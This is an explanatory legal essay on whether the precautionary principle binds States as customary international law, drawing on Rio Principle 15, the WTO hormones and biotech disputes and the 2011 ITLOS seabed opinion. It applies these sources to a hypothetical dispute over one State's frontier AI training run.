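# The precautionary principle in customary international law and the uncertain risk of AI catastrophe

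## What precaution says and how a rule becomes binding custom

The precautionary principle in environmental law and policy holds that where an activity threatens serious or irreversible harm, a government should not wait for full scientific certainty before acting against it. The principle developed first in national law, and accounts of it usually start with West German environmental policy. In 1992 governments adopted a global version as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration at the United Nations "Earth Summit" in Rio de Janeiro. Lawyers have argued ever since over whether precaution binds States that have not accepted it in a treaty. The main possible basis for binding them is customary international law (custom for short), the unwritten rules that bind all States because States generally follow them and accept them as law.

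The argument can now be applied to AI as well as to pesticides and fisheries. Suppose a company in State B is training an AI model at the limit of current capability, and the government of State A fears the model could cause mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Nobody can establish how likely that is. State A would like to be able to call the programme unlawful, not just reckless.

The difference affects what State A may lawfully do next. It is always free to take unfriendly steps that break no rule, such as ending voluntary aid. A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful, but that the law permits an injured State to take to make a State that has breached an obligation comply. For instance, State A might withhold what it owes State B under a trade agreement. Even a large danger is not a breach, so State A has to name an obligation and show that State B broke it.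 The International Court of Justice followed the same order in *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), first identifying what States owe and then treating legal consequences as following from a breach. If State A has misread the law, its countermeasure is itself unlawful.

### Principle 15, piece by piece

Under Principle 15, States "shall" widely apply the precautionary approach to protect the environment, "according to their capabilities". Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". Nearly every phrase limits what the principle could oblige a State to do.

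The damage must be either serious or irreversible, and the threat of it must be more than a bad outcome that somebody can imagine. In the roundtable volume *Precaution from Rio to Johannesburg* (Roch, Töpfer and colleagues, 2002), the Geneva law professor Laurence Boisson de Chazournes argued that precautionary measures need "a minimum of knowledge", in the form of scientific results with some consistency. Without that minimum, she thought, precaution would rule out technology altogether.

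Precaution differs from ordinary prevention because it applies to uncertain harms. A government that knows a chemical kills fish needs no special principle to act on that knowledge. Principle 15 rules out incomplete science as an excuse for delay, but it sets no threshold for how much evidence is needed before the principle applies. This is a problem for AI because the dispute is largely about whether the evidence of catastrophic risk has reached any threshold at all.

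State B could also argue that halting the training run would not be "cost-effective", because it would cost a great deal and achieve little if the company moved to State C. But the text also refers to capabilities, so a rich State with technical agencies owes more than a poor one without them. The whole text concerns the environment, and it is far from clear whether a disaster that kills people but leaves the natural environment intact counts as "environmental degradation".

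The Rio Declaration is also not a treaty and is not binding. Oddly, its precautionary clause uses "shall not", while the matching clause of the 1992 United Nations climate convention, which binds its parties, uses the softer "should not".

### Weak and strong versions

People often mean different things by precaution. Franz Perrez, the Swiss environment official who wrote the introduction to the 2002 volume, listed readings ranging from a right to act, through a duty to avoid risk, to a duty to co-operate. Three versions matter most for State A.

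- *Uncertainty does not excuse delay.* This is Principle 15 as written. A government may still decline to act, but it needs a better reason than unfinished science.
- *Uncertainty permits action.* A State that restricts an activity or an import before the proof is in does nothing wrong. The Cartagena Protocol of 2000, a treaty on genetically modified organisms, works largely in this way, and it allows measures against merely "potential" adverse effects.
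- *Uncertainty requires action, or shifts the burden of proof.* Here the State must act, or whoever wants to carry on the activity must first show that it is harmless. Boisson de Chazournes noted that in extreme cases this leads to a moratorium.

The permission version would protect State A if it banned imports of State B's AI products and State B complained, but it gives State A no ground for demanding that the training stop. State A needs at least the no-excuse version, and preferably the strong one, to make that demand. The burden of proof could well decide the case, because if nobody can establish the probability of an AI catastrophe, nobody can show that it is negligible either, and whichever side has to prove its point loses.

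Some of this disagreement is about wording. Several governments accept a precautionary "approach" but resist a precautionary "principle". Perrez thought the dispute over-politicised and mostly semantic, but the negotiators evidently disagreed. Bo Wahlström of the United Nations Environment Programme, writing in the same volume, described the final talks on the Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants in December 2000, where some industrialised countries were "very nervous" about what other industrialised countries ultimately wanted from precaution. Most developing countries that spoke on the point favoured strong wording. The nervousness was likely because "principle" suggests a norm that another State or a court could hold against a government, while "approach" suggests a flexible way of making policy that each government can adapt case by case. The International Court of Justice now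 writes "precautionary approach or principle" without choosing between the two.

### How custom is identified

The standard guide is *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. A customary rule exists if there is a general practice and States accept that practice as law. The practice and its acceptance, called *opinio juris*, each need their own evidence. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not be old. *Opinio juris* means that States act from a sense of legal right or obligation, not from habit or good sense.

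The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) describes practice without *opinio juris*, the belief that the practice is legally required, as a non-binding usage, and belief without practice as "mere aspiration". Precaution is open to both objections. A government may ban a doubtful pesticide only because voters are frightened, which is practice without the belief, or vote for a declaration on precaution and then do nothing, which shows at most the belief. The best evidence of *opinio juris* is conduct that burdens a State or runs against its clear interests, because a State seldom acts that way unless it thinks it must.

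The usual case for precaution as custom rests on how often the idea appears in treaties and declarations, and two of the conclusions limit what this can prove. Repetition across many treaties may indicate a customary rule, but does not necessarily do so, because a party to the climate convention, for example, may be cautious only because it signed the convention. A declaration that States adopt at a conference, such as the Rio Declaration, cannot create custom by itself, though it can be evidence of custom or contribute to its development. Under a third conclusion, the conduct of private actors does not count as practice, so AI companies do not make custom by publishing safety policies. States might make custom by requiring such policies and treating the requirement as something they owe to other States.

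A State is not bound by a customary rule if it objected clearly and persistently while the rule was forming and has kept up the objection. A government that has spent decades insisting on calling precaution an "approach" rather than a "principle" would presumably try to use this exception.

### General principles of law

State A might do better to rely on a general principle of law, a different source that does not depend on how States behave towards one another. The International Law Commission's *General principles of law* (2025) requires that the community of nations recognise the principle, which can be shown in two ways. The claimant can compare national legal systems across the regions of the world, find a principle common to them, and show that it is compatible with the international system. Alternatively, the claimant can show that the principle is built into international law itself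 and that the community of nations recognises it as such.

Precaution has a plausible start as a general principle derived from national law, since it began in domestic statutes. The case for it as a general principle formed within the international legal system is weaker. The UAE Mission to the UN objected that such principles are hard to distinguish from custom, which has two clear elements. Brazil said in its comments to the United Nations that general principles derive from national legal systems. One member of the International Law Commission also urged greater caution about the category. The Commission nevertheless kept the category and adopted the text on 27 April 2026 (International Law Commission, *Daily Bulletin*, 2026).

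### What an advisory opinion can do

Much of the authority on precaution comes from advisory opinions, in which a court answers a legal question from a body such as the United Nations General Assembly. These proceedings have no defendant, and the opinions are not binding. In 2025 the International Court of Justice discussed legal consequences only in general terms and did not apply them to any particular State. An advisory opinion therefore cannot establish that State B has broken the law or order it to stop.

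A court opinion cannot create custom either. The International Law Commission treats court decisions as a "subsidiary means" of determining customary rules, which makes them evidence of law that still rests on state practice and *opinio juris*. Such evidence carries a great deal of weight, and courts quote one another. The 2025 climate opinion, for example, quotes with approval a sentence about precaution from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011), an opinion on deep-sea mining. State A would cite both opinions, and State B would reply that neither is a judgment against anyone.

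### Prevention and due diligence: a mill on a border river

One relevant duty, the duty of prevention, is already custom beyond serious dispute. A State must prevent significant harm to the environment of other States, or of areas beyond any State, from activities under its jurisdiction or control. For example, if State B licenses a paper mill on a river it shares with State A, the duty applies to State B even though a private company owns the mill.

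The duty goes back to the Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada, over fumes from a Canadian smelter. In 1941 the arbitrators confined it to cases "of serious consequence" in which "clear and convincing evidence" established the injury. The International Court of Justice now holds that the duty arises once there is a risk of significant harm, even if no harm has occurred.

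State B owes due diligence, meaning the measures one can reasonably expect of a State, whether or not they succeed. The commission's 2001 articles on transboundary harm, quoted in UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*, require "all appropriate measures" to prevent the harm or at least minimise the risk. For the mill, this means laws on discharges, a study of the likely effects before the licence, inspections, enforcement, and notice to State A where appropriate. State B breaches its duty if it licenses a mill that might do significant damage downstream without studying the effects, but not if a valve fails despite all these measures and the fish die. How much State B must do depends on the probability and severity of the harm taken together, and on its means.

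Suppose the mill then switches to a new bleaching agent. Two studies suggest that it damages fish eggs, and a third finds no damage. Under the 1941 standard, State A would have no case. If due diligence includes precaution, State B must not ignore the two studies just because they are inconclusive. The 2011 opinion calls such evidence "plausible indications" of potential risk.

Due diligence is older than environmental law. According to a United Nations paper on the topic, it developed in the nineteenth century from practice on neutrality and the protection of foreigners. Its scope is still unsettled. Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand barrister, leads the International Law Commission's current study of it and introduced her first report in June 2026. She has asked whether there is a general customary duty not to harm the rights and interests of other States, or whether due diligence is only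 a standard of conduct attached to some other obligation. If it is only a standard, State A still has to find an obligation that covers AI.

### Four possible statuses, and what State A could plead

If precaution is an independent customary rule, State A could argue that State B had a duty to take precautionary measures against a serious or irreversible threat and breached it by taking none. That breach could allow State A to take countermeasures. State A would have to prove state practice and *opinio juris* for a rule with that content. If it relied on the version in which scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay, it would also have to identify the cost-effective measures that State B postponed.

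The precautionary principle may be a general principle of law. Such a principle can create obligations of its own, so State A could make much the same plea, but it would survey national legislation instead of what States do internationally. Courts mainly turn to general principles where treaties and custom leave a question open, and AI may raise such a question. But domestic precaution laws mostly govern what an agency owes its own public, so State A would have to explain why governments owe each other the same duty.

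Precaution may be a guiding principle that shapes how other rules apply without creating an obligation. The International Court of Justice gave it this status in the climate opinion. State A would then argue that State B breached its duty of prevention, and use precaution to argue that diligence required State B to act sooner and on weaker evidence. That could establish a breach, and so permit countermeasures, but only if the duty of prevention covers the kind of harm that State A fears.

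Precaution may instead be mere policy. State A could then cite it in negotiations, press for a treaty and withdraw favours it never owed, but it could not plead a breach based on precaution. Without another breach to rely on, State A would be acting unlawfully if it withheld what it owes under the trade agreement.

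## EC–Hormones, 1998: trade judges decline to decide

In 1997 the European Communities, as the European Union was then known in trade disputes, argued before an international tribunal that precaution had already become customary international law. The dispute concerned European directives, the first from 1981, that banned meat from cattle fattened with any of six hormones. Three occur naturally (oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone) and three are synthetic (trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate, or MGA). The ban applied to European farmers as well as to imports, but about 70% of the beef produced in the United States and Canada came from treated cattle.

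Both countries took complaints to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1996. The same three panellists heard both and ruled against the ban in August 1997. The Communities then went to the Appellate Body, which reviewed panel rulings on points of law. Lawyers use the name *EC–Hormones* for its decision, the WTO's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998).

### What the treaty required

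The complaints relied mainly on the Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), a WTO treaty on food safety and on animal and plant health. Article 5.1 requires members to base their health measures on an assessment of the risks. Article 5.7 lets a member act provisionally on the information it has when the relevant scientific evidence is "insufficient", as long as it seeks more information and reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

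Article 3.3 lets a member aim for more protection than international standards give. The Communities needed this because the Codex Alimentarius, the international food code, accepted five of the six hormones on condition of good veterinary practice. The Appellate Body called Article 3.3 "not a model of clarity", but concluded that a member who uses it must still comply with Article 5.1. So the Communities could aim for no residues from growth hormones, provided that a risk assessment supported the ban.

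Article 5.7 reads like a precautionary clause, but the Communities told the panel that they were not invoking it. They argued that the ban already rested on a risk assessment, and they wanted to use precaution to make Article 5.1 easier to satisfy.

### Three positions on status

The Communities argued that precaution had become a general rule of customary international law or, failing that, "a general principle of law". They said a risk assessment therefore did not require scientists around the world to agree on how likely or large a risk was, or other WTO members to judge the risk in the same way.

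The United States answered that precaution was an "approach" whose content varies from context to context, not a rule of customary international law. It added that even if precaution were a principle of law, it could not create a risk assessment where there was none.

Canada took a middle position. It thought precaution was not yet part of international law, but conceded that it was "an emerging principle" which might in future become a general principle of law, a source of international law separate from custom.

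### Why the Appellate Body left the question open

The Appellate Body said the legal status of the precautionary principle was still debated. It noted that some regarded the principle as having crystallised into customary environmental law, but said that whether WTO members had widely accepted it as general or customary law "appears less than clear". It declined to take a position on this "important, but abstract, question", calling it "unnecessary, and probably imprudent" to do so.

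The Appellate Body did not need to decide whether the precautionary principle was customary law, because the answer could not change the result. The panel had already found that even if the principle were custom, it would not override the explicit wording of Articles 5.1 and 5.2, the second of which lists what a risk assessment must take into account. The Appellate Body agreed. States can generally depart from custom by treaty in their dealings with one another, and WTO members had agreed to a text that requires risk assessments.

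The Appellate Body did not explain why a ruling would be imprudent, but a footnote suggests a reason. Less than four months earlier, the International Court of Justice had decided a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. In its judgment, the Court referred to new environmental norms but did not name precaution as one of them. If the Appellate Body had declared precaution to be customary law, it would have gone further than the Court.

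The WTO judges did say four things about how precaution relates to the SPS Agreement:

- The agreement does not list precaution as a ground for excusing a measure that otherwise breaks its rules.
- Article 5.7 reflects precaution, and so do the preamble and Article 3.3, which recognise each member's right to set a more cautious level of protection.
- A panel that has to decide whether the scientific evidence is sufficient should bear in mind that responsible governments commonly act with "prudence and precaution" where a risk to health is irreversible, for instance because it could kill.
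- Precaution does not by itself release a panel from the ordinary rules for interpreting treaties.

The third point comes close to treating precaution as a guiding principle. But the Appellate Body based it on how sensible governments behave, and did not say that any rule requires them to do so.

The Appellate Body left open whether precaution is custom. It argued that the treaty text prevails either way, so it could have reached the same result by the same reasoning even if precaution had been a settled customary rule in January 1998. State B would misread the case by citing the decision as a holding against custom. It could fairly quote "less than clear", but those words describe a debate that the judges then refused to settle.

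A qualification in the same paragraph may be more awkward for State A, because the Appellate Body said that precaution still awaited authoritative formulation "at least outside the field of international environmental law". Precaution could therefore have a firmer status within environmental law, and it is unclear whether an AI catastrophe would fall within that field.

### The same question in 2006

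The Communities tried again in *EC–Biotech*, a dispute over genetically modified products. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained about delays in European approvals, including an alleged general moratorium. The Communities now argued that precaution had "by now" become a fully fledged general principle of international law. They cited international instruments including the World Charter for Nature of 1982, the Rio Declaration and the Cartagena Protocol. They also cited national law, including Australian, Swiss and New Zealand statutes and decisions of the Indian Supreme Court.

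The United States replied that precaution met none of the elements of custom. It argued that precaution had no single agreed formulation, so it could not guide a State's conduct and was not a "rule". Precaution could not reflect state practice because its own supporters could not define it uniformly, and States could hardly follow something so undefined from a sense of legal obligation. This argument would probably also exclude many accepted customary rules, which are somewhat vague too. It works better against precaution in general than against a specific version of it, such as the rule that uncertainty does not excuse delay.

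The WTO panel in *EC–Biotech* noted that the Communities had not explained what they meant by a "general principle of international law". The phrase could refer to custom, general principles of law, or both, and the panel was prepared to consider either. It found the evidence mixed. Many conventions, declarations and national laws applied precaution, but most of them were environmental. Questions remained about the definition, and scholars disagreed. No international court or tribunal had yet authoritatively recognised precaution as general or customary law. The panel mentioned two judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea who had written separately in a 1999 case about bluefin tuna. One of them, Judge Laing, could not determine from the materials before him whether customary law included a precautionary principle.

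The EC–Biotech panel followed the Appellate Body and expressed no view on the precautionary principle's legal status because it "remains unsettled". The American Society of International Law (ASIL) likewise reported in *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* that the panel had decided it need not address the issue.

The WTO panel did explain what would have followed if precaution had been law. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account other relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties. The panel read "the parties" as all the parties to the treaty, here every WTO member. A customary rule or a general principle could qualify, but the Cartagena Protocol did not, because the three complaining countries had not ratified it.

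The effect would still have been modest. The panel thought that if a provision allowed more than one reading after all the other aids to interpretation had been used, it would have to choose the reading more in accord with the outside rule. A customary precautionary principle could therefore help settle the meaning of an ambiguous WTO provision, but could not change the meaning of a clear one. This is much less than State A wants, which is a customary obligation that State B can breach.

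### What counts as a risk

In *EC–Hormones*, the WTO Appellate Body did rule on how risk assessments may treat uncertainty. The panel had described risk assessment as identifying possible harms and then evaluating the "potential or probability" that they would occur. The Appellate Body objected to "probability" because it suggests some threshold of likelihood, whereas the treaty speaks of the "potential" for adverse effects, which means that they are possible. It held that a risk assessment does not have to establish any minimum magnitude of risk and may consider matters that no laboratory can quantify, because the relevant risk is the danger to people "in the real world where people live and work and die".

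Paragraph 186 also limits what counts as a risk under Article 5.1. Science can never show with absolute certainty that a substance will never harm anyone, and the Appellate Body agreed with the panel that this "theoretical uncertainty" is not the kind of risk the article covers. The risk must be ascertainable, since otherwise a government could not know or demonstrate that it exists.

These holdings set a threshold that depends on the evidence for a risk, not the risk's size. A government can ban a product over a one-in-a-million risk if an assessment supports the ban, but Article 5.1 does not allow a ban merely because nobody has ruled out the harm. This distinction will probably be the most useful part of the case for judging whether the evidence about AI amounts to more than theoretical uncertainty.

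In paragraph 194, the Appellate Body wrote that a risk assessment does not have to reach a single conclusion or adopt the majority view among experts. It observed that most governments follow mainstream science most of the time, but that an equally responsible government may act in good faith on a divergent opinion from "qualified and respected sources". Doing so does not by itself break the required "rational relationship" between the measure and the assessment. The judges thought this especially true where the risk is life-threatening and people perceive it as a clear and imminent threat to public health.

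In that passage, the judges said that disagreement may indicate scientific uncertainty when it is among qualified scientists who have investigated "the particular issue at hand". Eminence in a neighbouring field may not be enough. Whether a minority view supports a measure has to be decided case by case, and the passage permits governments to rely on such a view but does not require them to.

### Why the ban still failed

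The Communities had a dissenting expert. Dr Lucier, one of the scientists who advised the panel, estimated that of every million women then alive in the United States, Canada and Europe, about 110,000 would get breast cancer. He attributed one of those cases to eating meat from cattle treated with oestrogens as growth promoters, even if farmers used them as prescribed. The panel dismissed this as a statistical range of "0 to 1 in a million". The Appellate Body took the number more seriously, and worked out in a footnote that it could mean up to 371 cancers in the European Union. (That is one for each million of the whole population, men included, although Lucier had spoken of women.)

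The Appellate Body nevertheless found the estimate insufficient, for reasons other than its small size. Lucier did not present it as the result of studies of hormone residues in meat that he had conducted or supervised. The studies that did address those residues had concluded that the hormones were safe if farmers followed good practice.

The Communities' other evidence had a similar weakness. Monographs from the International Agency for Research on Cancer showed that the hormones posed a general risk of cancer, but they did not examine residues in the meat of treated cattle. For MGA there was almost no evidence. The United States and Canada had declined to submit their own assessments, saying they were proprietary and confidential, and the Communities lost on that hormone too. A State could face the same difficulty if it wanted to restrict a technology on the basis of data held by the developer.

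Perhaps the best argument for the ban was that farmers might misuse the hormones. The studies assumed good veterinary practice, so they did not show that the hormones were safe when farmers ignored the rules. The panel had excluded misuse from risk assessment as a matter for "risk management". The Appellate Body called the exclusion a fundamental legal error and said that assessors may consider abuse and failures of control. But the Communities had not assessed these risks. One conference paper offered a theoretical framework for studying them but did not investigate what happened on farms or at borders. The judges wrote that it might "at best" be the beginning of an assessment.

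The ban therefore breached Article 5.1, and with it Article 3.3. The Communities won some points. The Appellate Body held that a complaining country must make a plausible case against a health measure before the country that imposed it has to defend it, although it found that the United States and Canada had done so. It also reversed the panel's finding that the ban led to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. The record showed real public anxiety about cancer and black-market veterinary drugs, and the same ban applied to European farmers.

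The Communities were the cautious party in this dispute, but they had broken an obligation, and their good faith did not protect them from retaliation. They kept the ban in place, and the United States and Canada suspended trade concessions owed to the Communities.

### Provisional measures and the 2008 appeal

The Communities then commissioned 17 studies and rewrote the ban. A 2003 directive permanently prohibited meat from cattle treated with oestradiol-17β. For the other five hormones, it imposed only a provisional ban, this time relying on Article 5.7. The United States and Canada kept their sanctions, which the Communities challenged. *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008), the WTO appeal ruling in that dispute, explains how Article 5.7 works.

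A provisional measure must meet four conditions. The relevant evidence must be insufficient for an adequate risk assessment, and the government must act on the pertinent information available. It must then seek the further information needed for a more objective assessment, and review the measure within a reasonable time.

Scientific controversy alone does not meet the first condition, because a government can often assess a risk properly even when experts disagree, and may rely on the minority view under Article 5.1. But a single qualified and respected view can meet the condition if it casts so much doubt on the link between the evidence and the conclusions about risk that an objective assessment is no longer possible.

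If the only worry about a new sweetener is that science cannot exclude some unknown effect, a government has no basis for a ban, even a provisional one. If a few animal studies find tumours but nobody can yet say what they mean for people, the government may ban the sweetener provisionally while it finds out more. If a full assessment is possible, it may impose a lasting ban that the assessment reasonably supports, even if most experts would not support it.

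The WTO Appellate Body said that interpreters applying the four conditions must keep in mind that Article 5.7 reflects the precautionary principle. In an emergency, for example, a government will have to act on limited information, and a panel should take that into account when judging its later efforts. Precaution affects how strictly a panel applies the treaty here because the treaty text reflects it, so the argument does not depend on precaution being customary law.

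Article 5.7 fits long-lasting uncertainty less well. The Appellate Body described the insufficiency of evidence as "transitory", lasting only until the government obtains what is missing. A government must identify the gaps and make its best efforts to fill them, but it need not guarantee results. The report's general account of Article 5.7 does not specify how long a provisional ban may last if honest research keeps failing to produce an answer.

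The WTO report also shows that not invoking Article 5.7 in the first case later weakened the Communities' position. The United States pointed out that the Communities had argued in that case that the evidence on these same hormones was sufficient for a risk assessment, and now had to argue that it was not. The Communities lost on the sanctions. According to the case summary on InforMEA, a portal for environmental treaty law, the Appellate Body held that they had not established that the measure found unlawful in 1998 had been removed. This was not a finding that the new ban was itself unlawful.

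### How much the silence weighs

A court's refusal to answer a question is very little evidence of the answer. A WTO tribunal's refusal should count for even less than most, because its task is to decide whether members have complied with WTO agreements, and it uses general international law mainly to interpret them. The 1998 judges and the 2006 panel could both decide their cases without settling whether precaution was customary law.

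The Communities also wanted permission to protect their own consumers, whereas State A claims that a State has a duty to take precautions against harm to others. According to the WTO report of 2008, members have the right to take health measures but "are not required to do so". A dispute of this kind cannot show whether a State breaks the law by failing to take such precautions. Even if the Communities had established that the precautionary principle is customary law, State A would still have had to show that the rule imposes a duty rather than merely granting a freedom.

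The pleadings are better evidence than the rulings because in them governments publicly state what they think the law is. Their value is limited, since each party argued for the view that suited its trade interests, and a State's legal claims are most convincing when they go against its interests. Still, the pleadings show that major trading powers openly disagreed. They would also help the United States if it ever claimed to be a persistent objector, because in both *EC–Hormones* and *EC–Biotech* it denied that precaution was custom.

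The two refusals weaken State A's case in one respect. A State that relies on a customary rule has to prove it, and two tribunals, eight years apart, thought the matter unsettled. State B could reasonably cite them to insist on proof of practice and *opinio juris*. But the 2006 panel was describing the case law of its time when it said that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution, and the Seabed Chamber took up the subject five years later.

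## The Seabed Disputes Chamber, 2011: a trend towards custom

The Seabed Disputes Chamber (the Seabed Chamber) is part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) and deals with mining on the deep ocean floor. On 1 February 2011 its eleven judges unanimously gave their first advisory opinion. Unlike the WTO's judges, who had refused to comment on whether precaution is custom, the Seabed Chamber wrote of a "trend" towards custom. But State A could probably make more use of what the judges wrote about due diligence four paragraphs earlier in the opinion.

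### Why Nauru wanted an answer

Under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction is the common heritage of mankind, and the International Seabed Authority controls mining there. A company can explore for minerals only if a State that has joined the convention sponsors it. In 2008 two small Pacific States, Nauru and Tonga, each sponsored a company's application. The company Nauru sponsored wanted to look for polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, manganese, copper and cobalt.

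The legal scholar David Freestone (2011), in *Advisory Opinion of the Seabed Disputes Chamber*, put Nauru's population at under 10,000 and its annual output at $34 million. Its government feared that an accident at sea could leave it "losing more than it actually has". In 2010 Nauru proposed asking the Seabed Chamber specific questions about liability. The Authority's council preferred three abstract questions: what obligations sponsoring States have, when they are liable for a company's failures, and what measures they must take.

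State B is in a similar position to a sponsoring State, since a private company does the dangerous work and the government allows it. But a sponsoring State has joined a treaty that requires it to "ensure" that the company follows the mining rules, and State B has made no such commitment about AI.

The judges read "ensure" as a duty of due diligence, under which the State must "do the utmost" to make the company comply. Measures that were once good enough may become inadequate as scientific or technological knowledge advances. The State needs laws, regulations and administrative measures, which may include active supervision. A contract with the company alone is not enough.

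If a State has done all this and the company still causes damage it cannot pay for, the State does not have to make up the difference. This largely answered Nauru's worry. The Authority's council approved both applications that July, as the international lawyer Duncan French noted in *From the Depths* (2011).

### Regulations, due diligence and custom

The judges discussed precaution in paragraphs 125 to 135, where they made three separate statements that are easy to run together.

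Paragraph 127 concerns two sets of the Authority's regulations. The 2000 set covers nodules, and the 2010 set covers polymetallic sulphides, which form around hot springs on the seabed. Both require sponsoring States to apply a precautionary approach "as reflected in Principle 15". The judges held that the regulations turned this non-binding statement into a binding obligation. State A cannot rely on that obligation, because it comes from regulations that cover only prospecting and exploration for two kinds of mineral.

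In paragraph 131 the judges went further, calling precaution "an integral part" of the general due diligence obligation of sponsoring States and saying it applies even where the regulations do not. A sponsoring State must take all appropriate measures to prevent damage from its contractor's activities. This duty applies even when scientific evidence of possible harm is insufficient, provided there are "plausible indications of potential risks", and a State that disregards those risks breaches the duty.

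The Authority's standard exploration contract for sulphides requires the company to take a precautionary approach, but its older contract for nodules does not mention precaution. The judges concluded that a State sponsoring a nodule company must still impose this obligation through its own legal system.

The judges turned to custom only in paragraph 135. A growing number of treaties and other instruments had adopted the precautionary approach, many of them in the wording of Principle 15, and they thought this had "initiated a trend towards" making it customary law. In their view, the Authority's regulations and the sulphides contract reinforced the trend, as did the International Court of Justice's 2010 remark that precaution may be relevant to interpreting a river treaty.

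Read literally, paragraph 135 means that precaution was not yet custom in February 2011, or at least that the judges were not prepared to say it was. The judges also did not look separately for state practice and *opinio juris*. French pointed out that they relied on a general summary of trends, a habit he considered unfortunate but common among courts. Most of what they listed is treaty text, which does not by itself prove custom. The Authority's regulations seem especially weak evidence, since sponsoring States would have to follow them whatever custom required.

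The opinion ends with formal replies, on which the judges voted. In the reply on sponsoring States' obligations, the Chamber included the precautionary obligation in the regulations and described it as part of due diligence, but did not mention the trend towards custom.

### The comparison with impact assessment

Ten paragraphs later, the judges used firmer language for a rule they thought was already custom, the duty to carry out an environmental impact assessment (a study of an activity's likely effects before it goes ahead). In paragraph 145 they called this "a general obligation under customary international law", without mentioning a trend, and they repeated the point in the formal reply.

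The Seabed Disputes Chamber had better authority for treating environmental impact assessment as a customary obligation than for treating the precautionary approach as one. The International Court of Justice had held in 2010 that States accepted such assessments so widely that they might now be considered a requirement of general international law, at least where an industrial project risks significant harm across a border. The Chamber extended that reasoning to areas beyond any State's jurisdiction.

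The difference is probably not due to loose drafting, since the same judges wrote both passages within a few pages and cited the same 2010 judgment in each. Freestone thought the reference to a trend was perhaps the most significant thing they had said about precaution, and added that the opinion would itself strengthen the trend. He may have been right about its influence, but on the wording of the opinion, State A has a firmer customary claim to a study of the training run's effects than to precautions against them. Even that claim is limited, because the harm has to be of a kind the rule covers, and general international law does not specify what an assessment must contain.

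### What "plausible indications" adds to Principle 15

The Seabed Disputes Chamber supplied the evidence threshold that Principle 15 lacks, "plausible indications of potential risks", but gave no examples and did not explain where the phrase came from. The word "indications" suggests that some evidence is needed, though clearly not full proof. A purely theoretical possibility of harm would presumably not be enough, much as it was not at the WTO.

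French found the phrase troubling. Principle 15 refers to "threats of serious or irreversible damage", while paragraph 131 mentions neither seriousness nor irreversibility. He considered this a significantly lower threshold than in almost any other version of precaution. Under the 1996 London Protocol on dumping waste at sea, States act when there is reason to believe that the waste is "likely to cause harm".

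French considered two explanations and rejected both. The judges might have meant a looser form of precaution within due diligence, but they had written of "the precautionary approach" without qualification. They might instead have wanted a stricter standard for the fragile deep sea, but the Authority's regulations simply refer to Principle 15. French concluded that the judges had at best tried to say the same thing in different words. He also thought the confusion weakened what they said about custom, because it left unclear which version of precaution was becoming law.

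That last criticism seems right. The rest loses some force if one separates the gravity of the harm from the strength of the evidence. Principle 15 specifies how serious the feared damage must be but almost nothing about the evidence, while paragraph 131 does the reverse. A court could combine the two and require a State to act on plausible indications of serious or irreversible damage. State A would lose little under this test, because nobody disputes that an AI catastrophe would be serious and irreversible. Its difficulty would be showing plausible indications that one could happen.

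The judges also said less about what a State must do than about when it must act. It may not disregard the risk and must take "all appropriate measures", but they did not say that it must stop the activity. Further study, monitoring or limits on scale might be enough, depending on the case.

What is appropriate depends partly on the State. Freestone noted that the United States had reportedly introduced Principle 15's equivocal language about "capabilities" and "cost-effective" measures. The Seabed Chamber took "capabilities" to mean the scientific knowledge and technical capability available to a State in the relevant field, so precaution may demand more of developed States. Most of the other duties apply equally to rich and poor sponsoring States, because otherwise mining companies could set up in whichever country regulated them least. If State B hosts a leading AI developer, it could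 hardly plead general ignorance of AI, but it might argue that the company's expertise is not really available to the government.

### Bluefin tuna and nuclear fuel

The judges cited a single decision for the link between precaution and due diligence, ITLOS's *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999), and described the link as "implicit" there. The case arose because Japan was running an experimental fishing programme without the agreement of Australia and New Zealand, who complained that it took Japan's catch above the last agreed national quota. The two countries started an arbitration and, while the arbitral tribunal was being formed, asked ITLOS for provisional measures (temporary orders), including an order that the parties "act consistently with the precautionary principle".

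All three countries accepted that the tuna stock was severely depleted and at its lowest level in history. Australia and New Zealand said the experiment could endanger the stock further. Japan said the experiment posed no further threat and was necessary to estimate more reliably how well the stock could recover.

ITLOS said that it could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence, but found that the parties should act with "prudence and caution" and that urgent measures were needed. By 18 votes to 4, it ordered each country to keep its annual catch within the last agreed quota, which for Japan was 6,065 tonnes. Experimental catches had to count against the quota unless the other countries agreed otherwise. ITLOS did not use the word "precautionary" in its own reasoning or grant the request for an order in those terms.

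State B might borrow Japan's argument and say that it has to train frontier models to find out whether they are dangerous. The tuna order suggests a compromise, because ITLOS allowed the experiment to continue as long as total catches stayed within a limit that all three countries had once accepted. State A and State B have never agreed on a limit for AI training, so a tribunal would have no such figure to apply.

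Judges have disagreed about whether the tuna order was precautionary. Vladimir Golitsyn, then president of ITLOS, said in a speech printed in ITLOS's *The Contribution of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea* (2018) that "prudence and caution" in effect meant applying the precautionary approach. Judge Rüdiger Wolfrum, who had sat in the case, observed in 2001 that ITLOS had not spoken of a precautionary principle or approach.

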